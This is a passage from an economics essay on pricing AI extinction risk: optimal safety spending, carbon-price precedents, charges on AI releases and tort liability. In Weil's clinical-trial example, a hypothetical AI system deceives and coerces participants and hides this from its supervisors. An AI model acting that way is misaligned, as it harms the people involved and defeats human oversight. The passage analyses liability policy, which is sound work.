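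Counting everyone alive instead of only shareholders multiplies the loss by 47,000, or by 7,800 with the lower VSL. Adding later generations multiplies it by a further 17 at most in this table, though the very large populations that some philosophers expect would multiply it much more. Measured as a ratio, most of the gap between the company's loss and society's therefore comes from people already alive. In dollars, however, later people account for more than half of the loss whenever the discount rate is below about 1.6%.

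Suppose that releasing a new AI system would add $50 billion to the company's value and bring the public another $2.5 trillion in benefits. Shareholders come out ahead on average if the risk of extinction is below about 2.8%. If each life is valued at $10 million, the release is worthwhile for everyone alive only if the risk is below about 1 in 32,000. Including future births, discounted at 1% a year, lowers that limit to about 1 in 83,000. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that choosing between the last two limits would rarely change a decision, but using either of them instead of 2.8% easily could.

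### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. In the model, a representative person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after the spending, V is the wellbeing of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it. The best x is the one at which the last dollar does as much good as safety as it would have done as consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means

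s / (1 − s) = η · δ · L

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right side is 1.8%, and s is very nearly the same.

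The full calculation needs an assumption about how well safety spending works. Jones uses

δ(x) = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(−αx)]

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years, θ is 2, people discount later years at 1%, and future generations get no weight.

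With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
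| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The future generation in the last row is as large as the present population, and each member's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This gives later people about the same weight as a discount rate of 0.8% does in the births calculation. The total stake more than triples, but the optimal amount of spending less than doubles, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and takes away consumption that people value more.

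Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran ten million simulations. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time before the danger arrives from five to 20 years. The effectiveness of spending varied just as widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP when only living people counted and 18.4% when one future generation was included. It averaged 20.7% when the initial risk ranged up to 10% and no future generation was included.

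In a third of the selfish simulations the best spending was zero. That happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety, which is approximately when

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and WTP is 0.6, so the product is 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the spending were a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1. With a future generation in the calculation, the share of simulations with zero spending drops from 33% to 15%.

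The zeros depend partly on the shape of the formula for δ(x), in which the first billion dollars reduces the risk only slightly more than the second. If a few cheap experiments would remove a disproportionate share of the risk, some spending is worthwhile even when the risk is low. Jones's averages are equally sensitive to assumptions, since no data show what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove.

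Growiec and Prettner described a paradox in which danger makes people less willing to invest in the future. That paradox doesn't appear here, because all the spending goes on reducing the danger itself. Raising the initial risk from 0.5% to 2% nearly triples the optimal level of spending.

Jones later published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with the same main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year. In January 2026 he described the right amount as "way bigger than anything we're spending now", according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. In the slides, he also raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Gilson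 quotes Jones comparing the race between AI laboratories to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that it should keep racing because it may be safer than its rivals.

### What asteroid spending suggests

Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that people who stayed at home protected mainly themselves, and that a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays for AI safety protects everyone in the world, so what it gave up to fight Covid is a poor guide to what it will spend on AI safety.

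Chevalier instead compares AI risk with asteroids, which can also kill everyone regardless of who paid for protection. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on planetary defence since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that this work has halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country, which was about 1 in 400,000 a year. If so, valuing each American life at only about $0.75 million is enough to make the spending worthwhile over ten years. Jones's model uses $7.5 million per life, because the average person will have fewer years left when the danger arrives.

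The estimate is rough because it treats a smaller asteroid that hits the United States as if it would kill the entire population. Leaving those asteroids out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below any official figure. The public isn't indifferent either, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

Chevalier takes seriously the possibility that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of eight billion deaths, but also suggests that voters can't tell whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is adequate, and that countries rely on each other to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing. The explanations about voters and countries fit the underpricing argument well. They also concern only people now alive, who are evidently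 getting much less protection than their own VSL would justify.

The $820 trillion estimate may also be too low because it adds up individual deaths. A selfish person faces the same 10% chance of dying whether a tenth of the population is certain to die or there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* that many people consider the second case worse.

### When AI also lengthens lives

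Unlike the 2025 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* examines how large a risk society should accept to have AI at all. In one version, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | θ close to 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
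| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When θ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good life can get, and Americans are already close enough to it that even unlimited wealth isn't worth much risk to their lives. When θ is 1 or less, there is no limit, and any risk short of certain death is worth taking for unlimited wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and prefers the higher values of θ.

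Lashkari, however, infers a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how VSL rises with income. In Jones's framework, values that low would justify enormous gambles. But the studies cover people with ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about how much anyone would enjoy an income a thousand times larger.

Longer lives change the answer because they are measured in the same units as extinction. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200, and a person with θ = 3 will accept an extinction risk of 26.5% instead of 1.9%.

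Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI brings medical progress. With θ at 2, unlimited consumption and no medical progress, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. With medical progress, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%. Jones explains the increase by imagining a world in which the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubles their lifespans, it doubles the total amount of life in every future generation, so a planner who counts all generations equally will accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to get it.

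That result compares having AI now with never having it. In practice, companies more often choose between releasing a system now and releasing a safer one later. Suppose an immediate release would give each person alive one more year of life, on average, than a delayed one. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, so the total gain is about $2,050 trillion. For people now alive, the immediate release is then worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below about 2.4%. Shareholders in the earlier example would stop at 2.8%, so a company that cared only about its share price would, by coincidence, accept roughly the same level of risk as people now alive should.

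Most later generations would get the same medicine from a delayed release, so they gain almost nothing if the company hurries and lose everything if the release goes wrong. Counting them lowers the acceptable risk from 2.4% to 1.6% with a discount rate of 3%, to 1.0% with a rate of 1%, and to 0.15% with a rate of 0.1%. Here, unlike in the example where AI brought only money, counting the unborn can change whether a plausible risk is worth taking.

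An extra year of life for everyone may be a generous estimate of what hurrying would achieve. Jones argues in his 2026 slides that AI's benefits will arrive slowly, because the tasks AI can't yet do will limit progress, while its harms can arrive quickly. If hurrying gained people only a month on average, the risk worth taking for the sake of people alive today would fall to about 0.2%.

### Can governments leave out future generations?

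Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes and can justify the spending without counting anyone unborn. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. These estimates imply that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

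They propose a set of protective measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. If the measures cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives on average. At the lowest official VSL of $7 million, and with a 7% discount rate for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

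Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than 20 times the cost with a standard VSL and a 3% discount rate. The weak point is the size of the reduction, which is their own judgement. If the measures cut the risk by only 0.06 points, their benefits no longer exceed their cost in the conservative version of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley are also much more optimistic than Jones. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of American GDP for ten years, about $3 trillion, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.97%. Even Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of 0.1 points implies that each dollar reduces risk by more than 20 times as much, although their estimate covers other catastrophes as well as extinction.

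The two philosophers also argue that giving future generations full weight would justify policies too extreme to accept. If the 100 trillion expected future lives estimated earlier are valued at $10 million each, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $1,000 trillion, many times the world's yearly output. Voters would soon remove a government that acted on such figures, because it would raise taxes steeply and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might also pay researchers to stay out of dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

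Longtermists, who give high priority to humanity's long-run future, might think governments should do more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies. Shulman and Thornley reply that doing more would reduce the risk of extinction only slightly further, because the most effective measures already pass that analysis and later ones add little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped pathogen destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

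Jones's model is a rough check on this. Selfish spending lowers extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, spending that also accounts for one future generation lowers it to 0.56%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. Self-interest therefore achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction. A longtermist can reply that the remaining 0.17 percentage points still matter a great deal. If humanity would have 1.3 trillion future births without extinction, lowering the risk by another 0.17 points would save more than two billion of them in expectation.

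A stronger longtermist reply concerns delay. Shulman and Thornley expect measures that fail a cost-benefit test to do much less to prevent extinction than those that pass, but postponing a dangerous AI system could be very effective and also do great harm to people who need its cures. In the example of the extra year of life, suppose the extinction risk is 1.5% and waiting would remove it. Waiting fails the test if only living people count, but passes if people born later are also counted, at a discount rate of 1%.

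Shulman and Thornley still want governments to follow their citizens' preferences. Longtermists can try to persuade people to care more about the future, and governments can then add whatever people are willing to pay for it. Such persuasion may work. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, merely asking people to think about the long-term consequences raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. If each American gave $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion to spend on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild. Waiting for safer AI would require a far larger sacrifice from each person, who in the example gives up a year of life worth $250,000.

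## The social cost of carbon as a precedent

Governments have already put a price on one kind of harm to people who can't bargain. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to everyone, including people not yet born. It is a shadow price, a value that analysts assign to something that has no market price. American companies have never had to pay it, but federal agencies used it to judge whether a rule was worth its cost. If a rule costs industry $30 million and prevents a million tonnes of emissions, the climate benefit alone justifies it at $51 a tonne but not at $7.

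The Institute for Policy Integrity traces the method to Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy. American agencies adopted it after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that regulators setting fuel economy standards had to assign some value to lower emissions. The first government-wide estimates followed in 2010, and agencies have used the measure in more than 150 regulatory actions, according to Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon*.

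### From a tonne to a price

Economists start with projections of population, economic growth and emissions. They run a climate model twice, once with an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and compare the temperatures. Damage functions then turn the extra warming into money by estimating what it does to harvests, death rates, energy bills and coastlines. Finally, the economists discount each year's extra damage and add it all up:

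SCC = Σ (D′ₜ − Dₜ) / (1 + r)^t

Here D′ₜ is the damage in year t with the extra tonne, Dₜ is the damage without it, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose an extra tonne does $2 of damage next year, and the yearly damage grows by 1% a year until 2300, partly because a richer world has more to lose. The table compares this made-up example with the values the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 2023 for a tonne emitted in 2020, as listed in Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

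| Discount rate | Price in the example | Share from damage after 2100 | EPA value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $33 | 1% | |
| 3% | $100 | 23% | |
| 2.5% | $131 | 32% | $120 |
| 2% | $187 | 45% | $190 |
| 1.5% | $297 | 59% | $340 |

The extra tonne does the same physical damage in every row. Harm to people living after 2100 hardly affects the price at a 7% discount rate but accounts for more than half of it at 1.5%.

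### Four official prices

In 2021 the Biden administration set an interim price of $51 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using a 3% discount rate. This was the Obama administration's estimate adjusted for inflation. Between the two, the first Trump administration used $1 to $7, with discount rates of 3% to 7%, according to Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024). It reached those figures by leaving out damage in other countries and giving less weight to future generations, as the Common Dreams opinion piece *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less* points out.

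The two changes each cut the price by a factor of about seven. Leaving out other countries lowered it from about $51 to $7 at the same 3% discount rate, and raising the rate to 7% lowered it from $7 to $1.

There is a case for counting only American losses, since American voters elect the government and American companies pay to comply with its rules. But if every country does the same, each ignores most of the damage it causes, and all end up with more warming than they would choose together. A price on AI extinction risk that counted only American deaths would likewise leave out about 96% of the deaths.

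The EPA's 2023 report raised the central value to $190, with a discount rate of 2%. One reason for the lower rate, according to Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, is that market interest rates had fallen since officials settled on 3% in 2003. The EPA also linked the rate to economic growth, so damage counts for more in futures where people stay poor.

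The lower discount rate explains only part of the increase. In the example above, cutting the rate from 3% to 2% less than doubles the price, from $100 to $187, while the official price rose by a factor of 3.7. The EPA had also updated its damage estimates, drawing on several largely independent lines of evidence. Resources for the Future praised the use of several lines of evidence, though it had helped produce some of that evidence. The $190 figure still leaves out many kinds of damage, as EPA (2024) acknowledged.

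### How the federal price disappeared

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order that disbanded the working group responsible for the estimates and withdrew its guidance. The order said the calculation rested on weak science, was politically biased and had no basis in legislation.

In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued instructions for carrying this out, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). Under the guidance, the government would no longer keep a uniform estimate, and agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. They should consider only domestic effects unless the law required more. Even where a court had told an agency to count emissions in tonnes, the agency should not put a dollar value on them.

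Clark cited uncertainty, and the memo lists future economic growth, world population, new technology and the right discount rate among the things that analysts can't predict or agree on. These difficulties are real, and a price that goes from $120 to $340 when the discount rate changes by one percentage point is not a precise measurement. But an agency that adds up the other costs and benefits without a figure for emissions has in effect priced emissions at $0, which is outside the range of the estimates. Anyone who accepts uncertainty as a reason to drop the carbon price would never adopt a price for extinction risk, where the same uncertainties are larger.

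In 2025, the EPA proposed to repeal limits on power plant emissions. Its analysis put no dollar value on the additional carbon dioxide, whereas the previous administration had estimated the climate benefits of its rules at $270 billion. American Action Forum's *Trump To Repeal All GHG Regulations on Power Plants* calls this omission "most striking", although it also argues that such regulations are costly and inefficient. *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026) reports that the EPA repealed the 2024 standards in September 2026 and that the environmental group NRDC sued.

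In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding that such emissions endanger the public. It expects the repeal to add 8,300 million tonnes of emissions between 2027 and 2055, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). The EPA estimated that the net result would be between a loss of $180 billion and a gain of $920 billion, with gains in three of its four scenarios. None of the four scenarios included a price for climate damage.

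We can add one roughly by multiplying the extra tonnes by each of the earlier official prices.

| Price per tonne | Climate damage | Net result of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | not counted | −$180 billion to +$920 billion |
| $7 | $58 billion | −$238 billion to +$862 billion |
| $51 | $423 billion | −$603 billion to +$497 billion |
| $190 | $1,577 billion | −$1,757 billion to −$657 billion |

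At $190 a tonne, the repeal does more harm than good in every scenario. The calculation does not account for when the emissions occur, but this makes little difference at $190, because the EPA's price for later tonnes rises almost as fast as discounting reduces it.

A price might not have saved the standards, however. The EPA wrote in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), that it had not relied on any part of its cost-benefit analysis. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles to limit climate change. It modeled the effects on temperature and sea level but didn't convert them into dollars.

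The measure survives outside the federal government. New York uses a central discount rate of 2%, according to Cost of Carbon. Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* in October that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to the social cost of carbon.

Between 2016 and 2025, the federal social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide went from about $51 to a few dollars, back to $51, up to $190 and then to nothing. The science changed much less. A figure in official guidance protects later generations only while the people in office want it to. Future people would have no vote on a tax set by Congress either, but it would be harder to remove because repealing it takes a vote in both chambers.

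### Why the carbon price leaves out missing lives

Carbon models generally take the future population as given. If demographers project ten billion people in 2100, the model includes ten billion people both with and without the extra tonne of emissions. The damage is the difference in how well off they are. The individuals may differ between the two cases, but the model uses only their number and their incomes. When it includes deaths from heat, it counts a cost for each death but doesn't subtract the children those people would have had from the later population.

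The social cost of carbon therefore prices harm to people who will live, including many who haven't been born, but not the loss of lives that never begin. A risk of extinction even lowers the social cost of carbon. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone next year, there is a 1% chance that nobody will be around to suffer from the warming, so the $190 falls to about $188.

This makes carbon a good precedent for the girl born in 2030 who would die in a catastrophe in 2040. But the catastrophe would prevent the generation of 2060 from existing, so to count that generation, an official would have to add the value of a life compared with no life, which carbon models don't contain.

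### What would replace the tonne?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can work out the number of tonnes from the fuel burned, but AI has no unit that is both as uniform in the harm it does and as easy to calculate.

Computing power is the closest equivalent to a ton of carbon, because regulators can count chips and the hours they run. But the same chips can forecast the weather, test safety measures or train a dangerous system. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed charge per chip-hour would cover less of the risk each year.

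Large training runs are a better unit in some respects, because there are few of them and each produces a particular system that outsiders can test. But the danger depends heavily on what the developer then does with the system, and a charge on training would be the same for a system that is never deployed as for one that controls a power grid.

Charging for deployment would deal with that difference. But the charge would come too late if a system escaped during testing or caused a disaster while its developer was using it internally. To cover internal use, the law would have to count it as deployment, and regulators would need to know about it.

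Each additional ton of carbon also adds to the damage, whereas each additional AI release may not add to extinction risk. Suppose two companies plan to release nearly identical systems. There is a 1% chance that this design is fatal, and if it is, either release would kill everyone. The risk is 1% whether one company goes ahead or both do, so neither release adds any risk if the other happens anyway. A charge on added risk would then collect nothing from either company. The regulator would have to charge for the shared risk and split the bill, perhaps equally. But each company would then pay for only half the expected loss, and one that the full charge would have deterred might go ahead.

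### An illustrative charge

If the regulator does settle on a unit, the simplest charge is

charge = p × L

where p is the probability of extinction that the unit adds and L is the loss to everyone else if extinction happens. The damage function for carbon combines many separate effects, and researchers can check parts of it against past heatwaves and harvests. Here it shrinks to a single probability, and there are no past extinctions to check it against.

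At the earlier value of $10 million per life, L is $82,000 trillion for everyone now alive. It rises to $212,000 trillion if we add later births, discounted at 1% a year, and count each life that never begins as a death. The charge for one release would then be as follows.

| Assumed risk | Only Americans count | Everyone alive counts | Later births also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $34 million | $820 million | $2.1 billion |
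| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | $82 billion | $212 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $8.2 trillion | $21 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | $820 trillion | $2,120 trillion |

Moving down one row multiplies the charge by 100, a far bigger change than adding future generations makes.

The charge per hour of computing quickly becomes unpayable as the risk rises. Suppose training the system used 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours, and renting a chip costs $3 an hour. If everyone alive counts, a risk of 1 in 100 million adds about $3.40 an hour, which roughly doubles the cost of training. A risk of 1 in a million adds $342 an hour, and 1 in 10,000 adds about $34,000.

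Somebody has to choose which row of the table to use. The developer knows the system best, but it would save $82 billion for every one-in-a-million reduction it could win in the risk estimate. A government agency would depend on the developer's data and on current politics. An expert panel would be more independent, but AI researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%, while the EPA's three carbon prices differ by less than a factor of three.

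If the risk were 5%, the survey's median, no company could pay the charge, so it would amount to a ban. A regulator who believed that figure might as well prohibit the release until the developer showed that the risk was below some limit. This rule would still require estimating the risk, but only well enough to tell whether it was below the limit.

The charge could also stop releases that are worth having. A developer that expects to gain $50 billion will pay it only if the regulator estimates the risk at below about 1 in 1.6 million. In the earlier example, the public gained another $2.5 trillion, which made the release worthwhile for people now alive at any risk below about 1 in 32,000. Between those two levels, the charge blocks a release that would benefit them, because the developer pays for all of the risk but collects only 2% of the gains. The regulator could subtract a credit for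 public benefits, but it would then have to estimate those too, and developers would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

### A tax on AI chips

Jones has suggested a more modest idea, a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. It appears as a question at the end of the 2025 paper, which argues that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

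The government can set such a tax by deciding how much safety research it wants and choosing a rate that pays for it, so it doesn't need a probability for each system. If companies bought $500 billion of AI chips a year and the tax didn't change how many they bought, a 20% rate would raise the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify.

The tax gives developers no reason to be more careful, since careless and cautious ones pay the same amount per chip. It also makes safety experiments more expensive unless the government refunds the tax on them. I think it is still the most practical of these options, because officials can collect it now and adjust it as the research shows what is worth funding. But they would need another measure as well to make developers bear the cost of the risk they create.

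### When the expected loss has no limit

Multiplying a probability by a loss works only if the total is finite. Weitzman, whose work on uncertain discount rates led to declining rates, argued in 2009 that the total may be infinite. He called this argument the dismal theorem.

Suppose that each time people's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them, as it does when θ is 2. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that climate change halves consumption, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before.

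| Consumption left | Probability | Value of a dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 0.5% | 16 | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 0.25% | 64 | 0.16 |
| 1/16 | 0.125% | 256 | 0.32 |

The last column doubles at every step, so its sum has no limit. A dollar certain to reach people in these futures would have infinite value on average, and we should give up almost everything today to provide it. If each halving were only an eighth as likely as the one before, the last column would shrink by half at each step and add up to 0.08.

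Economists say that a set of probabilities has a fat tail when the chance of an extreme outcome falls slowly compared with how bad the outcome is. Weitzman thought that climate change was like this, because the limited evidence on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide can't rule out extreme warming. If so, a standard estimate that leaves out the tail may miss most of the expected loss.

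Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that people would give up nearly everything to avoid a minuscule chance of ruin, but they accept such chances when they cross roads and drive to work. It would also justify unlimited spending on any other danger with a similar tail, however remote, and we can't spend without limit on all of them. He added that governments can learn as the climate changes and cut emissions faster if the news is bad.

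The last point is weaker for AI, because a fatal system might give no useful warning. His objection about the value of a dollar seems right to me. Weitzman accepted that putting a finite value on humanity's survival would make the answer finite, but pointed out that it would then depend heavily on the value chosen.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to extinction, because its infinity comes from survivors whose consumption is close to zero, and extinction leaves no survivors. In the welfare formula introduced at the start, the years after extinction are worth zero, while a life of near-starvation can be worth minus a million. Taken literally, the assumption behind the theorem implies that extreme poverty is far worse than extinction.

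A similar problem arises with the number of future lives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise have a trillion more people, and that each further 1,000-fold increase in that number is 100 times less likely. The first possibility adds 100 billion expected lives, the second a trillion, and the third ten trillion. The sum grows without limit, so a charge based on it would too.

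An official can avoid this by limiting how much the future counts, which a constant discount rate does automatically. At a rate of 1% a year, the charge for a one-in-a-million risk stays at $212 billion even if humanity would otherwise last for a billion years. At 0.1%, it is $1.38 trillion.

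## Liability when no plaintiff survives

Officials who set a charge on AI releases have to estimate the danger before any harm occurs. A court waits for the harm and then makes whoever caused it pay, though the prospect of paying can make people careful beforehand.

Suppose the man with the bonfire knows he will have to pay for any house he burns down. His 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying $2 million of his neighbours' property now costs him $2,000 in expectation, so he pays $100 to haul the waste to the dump, even without a rule about bonfires. But if his savings are only $50,000, he can pay at most that much, and his expected payment falls to $50. Adding the $20 expected loss on his shed brings the total to $70, which is less than the $100 for hauling, so he lights the fire. Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof".

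A large AI company becomes judgment-proof too if the harm is big enough. At $10 million a life, damages for an accident that killed 175,000 people would equal the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. An accident that killed a million would cost its shareholders no more. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

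After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, no court would exist to hear it and no company would exist to pay damages. The law can make AI developers liable for causing it, but they know they would never be sued.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their systems cause smaller harms. Tort law lets people sue over most harms other than a broken contract. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's own loss, and sometimes add punitive damages. Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of uninsurable harm, meaning harm so large that no insurer or company could pay compensation for it and no working court could collect it.

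The main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, each suffering $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

The developer probably didn't expect the system to behave this way, and couldn't have been sure that the failure would be so small. Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil would also let lawmakers send part of such awards to a fund for AI safety.

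The jury would estimate the risk that a reasonable developer should have recognized at the time of release. The award would also depend on whether preventing the small harm would have made the catastrophe less likely. If an AI system misprints a drug label because of a typo in its instructions, fixing the typo would not make the system less likely to deceive, so there would be little reason to add punitive damages.

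### An award of $830 billion

Weil gives a more extreme example in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. An AI system causes some ordinary harm, but its release could have gone far worse. There was a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would kill a million people, and a one-in-a-million chance that it would wipe out humanity. The expected number of deaths is

(1/10,000 × 1 million) + (1/1,000,000 × 8.2 billion) = 100 + 8,200 = 8,300

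At $10 million each, these deaths amount to $83 billion. That would be the right award if every such release ended in court. If only one in ten leads to harm that someone can sue over, the other nine developers pay nothing, so the award has to be

$83 billion ÷ 1/10 = $830 billion

The same correction applies to the clinical trial. The $2 billion award assumes a lawsuit was certain to follow the release. If the chance of a lawsuit was one in ten, the award should be $20 billion.

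As Weil understands it, insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths. An award of $830 billion is 83 times that limit and nearly half of Anthropic's value. Weil's original paper used $1 trillion as the most that could be insured, which would be just enough to cover the award. Adding later generations, with the births and discount rates used earlier, raises the award much further.

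| Who counts | Expected harm | Award if one release in ten leads to a lawsuit | Multiple of the $10 billion insurance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | $83 billion | $830 billion | 83 |
| Everyone alive and later births at 3% | $126 billion | $1.26 trillion | 126 |
| Everyone alive and later births at 1% | $213 billion | $2.13 trillion | 213 |
| Everyone alive and later births at 0.1% | $1.38 trillion | $13.8 trillion | 1,380 |

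If later births are discounted at 1% a year, the award exceeds the company's entire value. An award that large brings back the problem of bankruptcy, which punitive damages were meant to avoid.

If a company can pay at most $1.75 trillion and is sued after one release in ten, punitive damages can make it account for at most $175 billion of expected harm. An extinction risk of about 1 in 470,000 reaches that limit if only living people count, as does a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million if later births also count, discounted at 1% a year. Risk above these thresholds doesn't increase the damages the company can expect to pay. If the company could pay only with $10 billion of insurance, the threshold for living people would fall from 1 in 470,000 to 1 in 82 million.

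### What American courts allow

A jury can award punitive damages only if the plaintiff wins the case, which in ordinary negligence means identifying a reasonable precaution the defendant failed to take. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip. Nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so a plaintiff will often struggle to name the missing precaution.

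Weil would therefore apply strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. American law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts could extend it to training and releasing advanced AI without changing the doctrine much, though Weil doesn't expect them to do so soon.

Punitive damages would require a bigger change, because courts award them only for malice or for recklessness, roughly meaning conscious disregard of a serious risk. A plaintiff might quote Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. But a developer that worries about the danger, runs many tests and then releases the system looks less reckless than one that never tested, even though the two systems may be equally dangerous.

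Weil replies that the requirement has little to do with deterrence. The legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for cases in which wrongdoers escape paying. If only one victim in four sues, a court should award four times the harm, even if the defendant intended no harm. Courts have not adopted the idea, and Weil admits they are unlikely to adopt his proposal. He thinks a statute is more realistic.

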